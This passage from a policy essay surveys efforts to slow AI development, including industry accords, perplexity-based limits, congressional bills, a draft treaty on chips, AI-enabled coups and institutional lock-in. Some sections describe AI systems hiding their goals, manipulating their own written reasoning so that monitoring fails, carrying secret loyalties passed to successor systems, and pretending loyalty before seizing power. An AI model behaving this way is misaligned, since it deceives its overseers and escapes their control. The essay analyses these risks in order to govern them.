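OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed slowing down. A limit that kept every company in its current position would benefit whichever one was ahead. Companies further behind therefore have a reason to reject the limit, even if it is a good idea.

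On 29 September, President Trump and six American firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the firms as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord may make AI development more careful, but it does little to slow it.

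### A shared limit, and how to measure it

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that labs agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the limit rise as safety methods improve, and that a lab have to show its safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. They argued that without shared rules, cautious labs would fall behind.

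*People must remain in control of the future* does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary on it, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a fair description of the text as written, because restraint in the games described earlier depended on detection and penalties. OpenAI's proposal has neither, though it does include a way to measure progress.

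That measure is perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). A language model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the model's log-perplexity is

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*)/*n*

A lower score means better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI used the formula in this form, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, the model that did the mathematics gave it 47%, and a model scoring 0.69 would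 give it 50%.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that they depend on how a model divides text into tokens and on which text it has to predict. Suppose the sum of −ln *p* over a passage is 990 for two models. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, they score 0.99 and 0.79, although they predict the passage equally well. An inspector could solve this by testing every model on the same text and dividing the sum by the number of characters instead of tokens.

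In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A lab could, for example, stop improving its model's predictions just short of the limit, then use reinforcement learning to make the model far better at hacking without improving its perplexity.

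A limit on perplexity alone could make AI more dangerous as well as harder to measure, because it might encourage developers to train models hard to achieve difficult goals. Pachocki warns in *An Alien Mind* that a model with good values can learn to reason its way around them if developers push this kind of training far enough.

However, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity much better for this purpose than a limit on computing power, because labs are learning to get more out of the same computers. Perplexity could be one of several measures, alongside the tests O'Shei wants of what an agent does with access to real tools.

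The exchange between the companies was a small act of cooperation. OpenAI published its scores even though they helped competitors see how far it had got. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's and offered to collaborate. Rivals seldom reveal such private information, but neither company has yet agreed to stop at any particular score.

### Antitrust law and Congress

AI companies that agreed to slow down together could look like a cartel, as the ten banks might. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety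 work didn't have to wait for a waiver.

Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, especially since in December Anthropic and OpenAI were still disagreeing about how to measure progress. The suit could still make company lawyers nervous about joint limits. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If Congress set the limits itself, companies would need neither an exemption nor guidance, because they would be obeying a law rather than making a deal.

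Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | Distinctive provisions | Direct control over pace |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | None beyond the power to block |
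| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Over releases |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for some harms | Over how fast capabilities grow |

A rule on releases would still let a company improve a model for its own use. This matters more now that companies use their models to build the next ones. Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the speed of improvement, but most of its measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028, well after the date by which Amodei fears a group of agents could take over the internet.

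Amodei now also supports a law that would limit the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The theory of collective action predicts that a company would ask for a law that binds both itself and its rivals. Legislators may still refuse to pass one if they fear China more than AI.

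### Agreements between countries

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

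Four of the most important actors did not sign the Paris Call, although its signatories gave up little. Even a strict version could not have set the pace of AI without the two countries that lead its development.

Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Altman had already told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI, and he and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, The Decoder reports. These calls make it easier for a willing government to propose a treaty, but no government has to act on them. Negotiations can also be slow, as with the talks on autonomous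 weapons, which took 13 years to reach agreement on drafting rules.

The United States and China have taken a more modest step together. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House moved to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his second essay. A hotline doesn't limit AI development, but it might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

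### A design for stopping altogether

At a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Scher and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented a draft treaty that goes much further. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI systems. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council. Scher and colleagues believe a deal between only those two countries would gain just a couple of years before someone else caught up, so they want the coalition to press all other states to join.

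The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could do smaller runs freely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would already have covered it.

Inspectors would check compliance mainly through the chips:

1. Intelligence and police agencies find existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.
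2. Governments track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them.
3. Owners move every large group of chips to a monitored site. Outside these sites, nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Inspectors at the sites check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this work.

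The treaty would also have to restrict research, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows what it would take to train a model that needed 10²⁴ operations when the treaty began, assuming that research continued at that rate and one chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

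| Years of further research | Operations needed | Time on 16 unmonitored chips | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | About 2 years | At the ban |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 80 days | Needs approval |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | Needs approval |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | Unrestricted |

Within five years, anyone with half a million dollars of chips could legally and secretly train a model as capable as those at the treaty's original upper limit. A single breakthrough could shorten that period. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth almost two years of ordinary progress.

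Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest someone had broken the rules. But the Soviet Union hid its huge biological weapons programme for years, and a small team with a new algorithm would leave far fewer traces.

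If a state openly broke the rules, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting its AI projects. A country outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and the machines that make them.

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would have major drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their power to track chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues expect uncontrolled superintelligence to concentrate power even more. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist and suggest starting with openness and confidence-building measures.

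They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these sacrifices. Amodei considers stopping AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build it first, believes companies can build it safely and thinks it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His fear of authoritarian states is a better argument against a pause by the United States alone than against a treaty that also binds China. Losing decades of medical progress would do serious harm in either case, even though the draft treaty exempts AI built for specific safe uses. How much weight that harm should get depends largely on whether Amodei is right that careful companies can make the risk very small.

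The draft may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted to halt AI development before anyone trained a system that could automate much of AI research, and warned that governments would otherwise need to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. By September 2026 Amodei was describing AI's ability to build its successors as the main reason for faster progress. A treaty that did not restrict the use of today's models might therefore fail to stop the research it was meant to prevent, and such restrictions would be more intrusive than anything in the draft.

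### What AI adds to the bargaining

AI has increased both the potential gains and the dangers, and the effect on rivals' choices depends on who an accident would harm. In the two-state game, each state got 2 if both adopted the technology and 1 if only the other did. Suppose AI companies come to believe that racing together is worth only 0, while stopping alone is still worth 1. Each should then stop if its rival won't, though it would prefer that the rival stop instead. But agents that took over the internet would also harm a company that had stopped. If that lowers the value of stopping alone to −1, each company again does better by racing, whatever the other does. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face can therefore make leaders want a joint limit without making any of them willing to stop first.

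AI has done less to help rivals trust each other. METR's evaluators are people, and the draft treaty would at first rely on human inspectors with physical access to the chips. An AI auditor of the kind Forethought proposes could take over some of these checks if each side trusted it, but OpenAI already has trouble monitoring its own models. It monitors them partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

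Altman and Brockman want the first shared limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so by their own test it may need to come soon. Pachocki also says the best argument for building smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI, for example by fixing software before attackers can exploit it. A limit that stopped only the careful companies would weaken that defence. He therefore wants safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies can enforce on everyone, and hopes companies will often slow down voluntarily until those standards exist.

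## Who would be doing the choosing?

Whoever enforced safety standards on every AI developer would have a great deal of power. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China would form the first executive council, so two governments would decide how far AI development may go on behalf of about eight billion people. That path would count as chosen, because the main actors could have agreed on something else, but most of the people living with it would have had little say.

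The four positions differ partly because they concern different choosers. Assadi looks at the dominant actors, while Kulveit and colleagues look at the influence of people in general. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas allow that an AI system might steer, and Jedlička pays most attention to the public. If the heads of a few governments and AI companies agreed to automate nearly all work, Assadi and Kulveit could agree on all the facts, yet Assadi could call this a choice and Kulveit could reply that most people had lost their ability to choose.

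### Agreement among many parties

A company or country that built superintelligence could gradually turn into something like a world government, according to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Its leaders would have to decide whom the systems obey and who may change their instructions. If the systems soon did nearly all the world's work, those leaders would in effect be deciding for everyone, and whether to give power back would also be up to them. Forethought would therefore prefer that superintelligence be built by several countries together, or by one country in which many people share power.

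The leading country might accept this out of self-interest. Forethought reasons that 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. If a leader values a share *x* at √*x*, so that each extra slice matters less than the last, a certain 80% is worth 0.89 and the gamble is worth 0.8. That leader should accept any guaranteed share above 64%. But a leader who mainly wants to be stronger than everyone else may not think this way, and the other countries would need some reason to believe the guarantee.

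Some of those countries have bargaining power. Firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make chips and equipment that a leading country could not quickly replace. Their governments would have the most influence early, before AI helped the leading country build its own factories.

Temporary agreements may also attract hesitant partners. The countries that set up Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements and replaced them with permanent ones nine years later. Forethought thinks the interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But Intelsat was an easier case than superintelligence, because a satellite network could not have given one member control over the rest.

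Even an agreement among all governments would leave people out. Many governments don't answer to their citizens, and nobody can consult people who haven't been born.

### A few people with loyal machines

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people, or even one, could seize control of a country, including an established democracy, once AI can replace the soldiers and officials every ruler now needs.

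They imagine a government that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots may carry out an illegal order. The head of an AI company might also tell its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and those systems would pass the loyalty on to the ones they designed, until some of them were running military equipment. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan a takeover or hack into the army's robots.

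All of these scenarios require AI far more capable than anything that existed when they were written, in April 2025. The ones about loyalty also require armies or governments to depend on AI. But by then researchers had built models that hid their real goals until they could act on them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. Each rule depends on the other. Suppose each supplier's systems have an independent 10% chance of a secret loyalty. If one supplier equips the whole army, the risk of a coup is 10%. If five suppliers equip a fifth each and plotters need three of them, the risk falls below 1%. But if a fifth of the army is enough, the risk rises to 41%, because a secret loyalty in any one supplier's systems would suffice. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions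 when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so adding suppliers could backfire unless the rest of the army can stop any one part of it.

A single national or international project could slow AI down more easily because it would have no close rivals to race against, but it would also be easier for one person to capture. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

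### Lewis's Conditioners

The writer C. S. Lewis worried about power that would outlast any coup. In The Abolition of Man (1943), he argued that humanity's so-called power over nature is really the power of some people over others. People who own aeroplanes and radio can use them to bomb others or spread propaganda. Each generation also has power over later ones, because it changes the world they inherit. If one generation learned to shape its descendants' minds completely, through selective breeding and a perfected psychology, everyone born afterwards would be its subject. Even within that generation, a few hundred planners, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, might rule over billions.

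Lewis thought the Conditioners wouldn't really be choosing either. Earlier teachers passed on a morality that bound them too, but the Conditioners would decide which morality to produce. They couldn't be guided by duty or goodness, because they would be deciding whether to make people believe in them. That would leave only their own impulses, which come from heredity, digestion and chance. He concluded that humanity's conquest of nature would end with nature in control of humanity.

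His argument about later generations is the stronger of the two. The argument about the Conditioners assumes that people stop caring about a value once they understand what causes it and could remove it. But parents may know that they are honest only because of how they were raised, and still want honest children. So kind and thoughtful Conditioners seem possible, although the people they designed would be unable to reject the design.

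### AI systems as the choosers

People might willingly give AI systems control over the path of technology. Suppose well-informed voters put an AI system in charge of economic policy and keep the right to replace it every ten years. They are still choosing as long as they can use that right in practice. If they hand over control permanently, only the first voters will have had a choice.

AI systems could also take control without anyone's consent. Forethought points out that a coup might lead to this if the plotters relied on systems that only pretended to be loyal and later seized power. Those systems might steer the future deliberately, but towards goals that no person had chosen.

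Consent becomes more complicated if AI systems have interests that matter morally. Forethought wants people to work out what rights, if any, these systems should have, and to keep early decisions temporary because nobody yet knows enough to settle the question. If AI systems deserved a say, letting only humans choose the future would exclude many of those affected. But if each copy of a system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could decide elections by running more copies.

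### Coordination at other people's expense

Cooperation within a group can harm everyone outside it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, discusses such cases in *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020). When someone bribes a politician, the two cooperate and the public is worse off. Members of a cartel cooperate to charge their customers more, and in experiments pricing programs have learned to do much the same.

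The payoff table for the two-state game leaves out what happens to these outsiders. Suppose two repressive governments each shelter the other's exiled dissidents. Each gets a payoff of 2 while both do so and would get 3 if both stopped, but neither trusts the other to stop. An AI auditor that could check on both governments would solve their problem, but the dissidents would lose their refuge.

Plotters also find it hard to coordinate. An officer may be willing to join a coup only if thirty others do, but asking the wrong colleague could mean prison. A mediator that revealed the names only once enough officers had agreed would remove most of that risk. Citizens who wanted to resist a dictator could use the same mediator, so it is hard to say in general which side would benefit more.

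Forethought calls its proposals "defence-favoured" because it wants developers to pick the designs that are hardest to abuse. One design would let a public watchdog's AI read an institution's internal records, compare them with its public statements and report only the discrepancies. Forethought thinks such oversight could have prevented hundreds of wrongful prosecutions in Britain, where the Post Office trusted a faulty computer system over the people who ran its branches. Another tool would search an organisation's rules for loopholes someone could use to seize control. Members could close these loopholes if they all had the tool, but a small group with sole access could exploit them.

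Privacy is harder to get right. A matchmaking system that knows what everyone wants would help a police state if its data were widely available, and would help criminals find each other if the data were completely secret. Forethought admits that it doesn't know how best to handle this, or which designs are best overall. It also thinks somebody is close to certain to build coordination tools, so it accepts something like the determinist view of their arrival and tries to influence their form and who gets them first. That seems sensible, but a government that wanted to spy on its critics could probably adapt a tool designed for watching officials.

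### Goals that outlast their authors

Whoever ends up choosing might be able to make the choice last. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make an extreme form of lock-in possible. Past governments changed because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology favoured different values or their own supporters rebelled. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. An institution run by AI could avoid all of these problems in three steps:

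1. It would store its goals in AI minds as well as in writing. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a modern dilemma, but people could ask a stored mind. Copies in many places would protect the record from disasters.
2. It would check its working systems for changes in their goals and reset any that had drifted. It could also put important questions to many systems and follow the majority.
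3. It would use its economic and military dominance to stop anyone else from building dangerous weapons, creating a rival institution or escaping into space.

Voting can make errors very rare. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of departing from the original goals on some question. A majority of three would go wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. But these figures hold only if the systems err independently. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so Finnveden and his co-authors suggest using systems with somewhat different experiences.

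They are confident that such an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, partly because it could halt technological and social change if change threatened its goals. They also think it more likely than not that one could last a trillion years, unless alien civilisations interfere. These claims are only about what people could build. They depend on developers learning to align AI far more reliably than they can now, and on one institution or coalition becoming dominant.

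Lock-in can leave room for choice. An institution could permanently protect free elections, for instance, and let voters change everything else. The danger is that people might fix their goals before they understand them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after 20 years, or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computing, unless people renew them. The computing deadline would arrive sooner if AI sped up social change. Neither deadline would help much if the people in power could renew the law by themselves.

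### Whether an unchosen future would be worse

If nobody manages to choose, competition will continue to shape the path of technology. Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the possibility that this would permanently destroy most of the future's potential value. As Assadi explains, competition favours whatever survives and spreads, whether or not it is good. What spreads is often good too, since the present world contains many good things and is largely a product of competition. But it would be strange if the two matched perfectly, and the best possible futures may be many times better than merely good ones.

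In a simple model, competition selects one of 1,000 possible ways to organise society. Each has one score for how well it competes and another for how good it is, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the most competitive society will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the typical one, while the best society will be about 3.2 better. Competition therefore does much better than picking at random, but it achieves only half of the possible improvement.

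The same calculation applies to whoever does the choosing. If a dictator's preferences had a correlation of only 0.2 with what is good, the dictator's favourite society would be about 0.65 standard deviations better than the typical one, and competition would have led to a better society. Nobody knows the real correlations. But the argument for value erosion shows only that competition falls short of the best choice. The people or systems that actually gained control might choose something much worse than the best.

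Robin Hanson has made some of the strongest arguments for keeping competition. In *Will World Government Rot?* he observes that individual firms grow more slowly as they age, large software systems become so tangled that their owners eventually replace them, and empires rise and fall. Industries and ecosystems keep improving because new members replace the ones that decay. Hanson asks whether a world government would be more like a firm or more like an industry. If it were like a firm, nothing would be left to replace it when it decayed. He also thinks rulers without outside rivals would find it easier to suppress dissent, and that one bad decision could ruin the whole world.

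A more capable world government might be worse still. Hanson invented futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. He hopes it would govern much better than existing systems, but warns in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that better government could weaken competition between societies and let their cultures drift into dysfunction faster. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he imagines a world government that aims to preserve itself and please its residents. It might keep people comfortable and prevent any rival from emerging while humanity shrank towards extinction.

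For similar reasons, *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) rejects a proposal that humanity, once it is safe, should spend centuries or even millions of years working out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible. Whoever enforced the delay would need enormous power to stop everyone who wanted to go ahead sooner.

Rivalry can also protect people from their rulers. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that people can now leave a badly governed country, but a global state would be almost impossible to escape. Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), argues that totalitarian governments need successors who still believe in the system. To keep up with freer countries, they have to let those successors see how people live elsewhere, which tends to weaken their belief. A world government would leave no freer countries to compare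 with, and AI systems that never died or changed their minds would remove the need for successors. But death may matter less than Caplan supposes. Forethought cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer.

The argument about rulers is more convincing than the argument that competition corrects errors. Competition can correct a mistake only if somebody avoids it and survives. When all competitors are racing to build the same dangerous technology, there may be nobody left to learn from the failure. Hanson judges societies largely by how well they adapt and spread, but supporters of the value erosion argument doubt that this is the right measure.

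People can keep many of the benefits of rivalry without leaving everything to it. In *Robin Hanson on libertarian thought*, Kling quotes Hanson as caring more about healthy competition than about limiting government for its own sake. Kling notes that the U.S. founders built competition into the government through regular elections, separate branches and a federal system. Such competition can be part of a chosen future, but it is much harder to set up among sovereign states.

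Assadi doesn't conclude that people should try to prevent value erosion whatever the consequences. If competition determines history, deliberate efforts to stop it may achieve very little. They could also make other dangers worse. A world government, the most obvious remedy, could become a global tyranny. Suppose a campaign for world government cut the chance of value erosion from 30% to 25% but raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 2% to 6%. The campaign would do more harm than good if tyranny were more than 1.25 times as bad as value erosion. Assadi thinks promoting coordination among many states may be better, since it could restrain competition without putting everyone under a single government.
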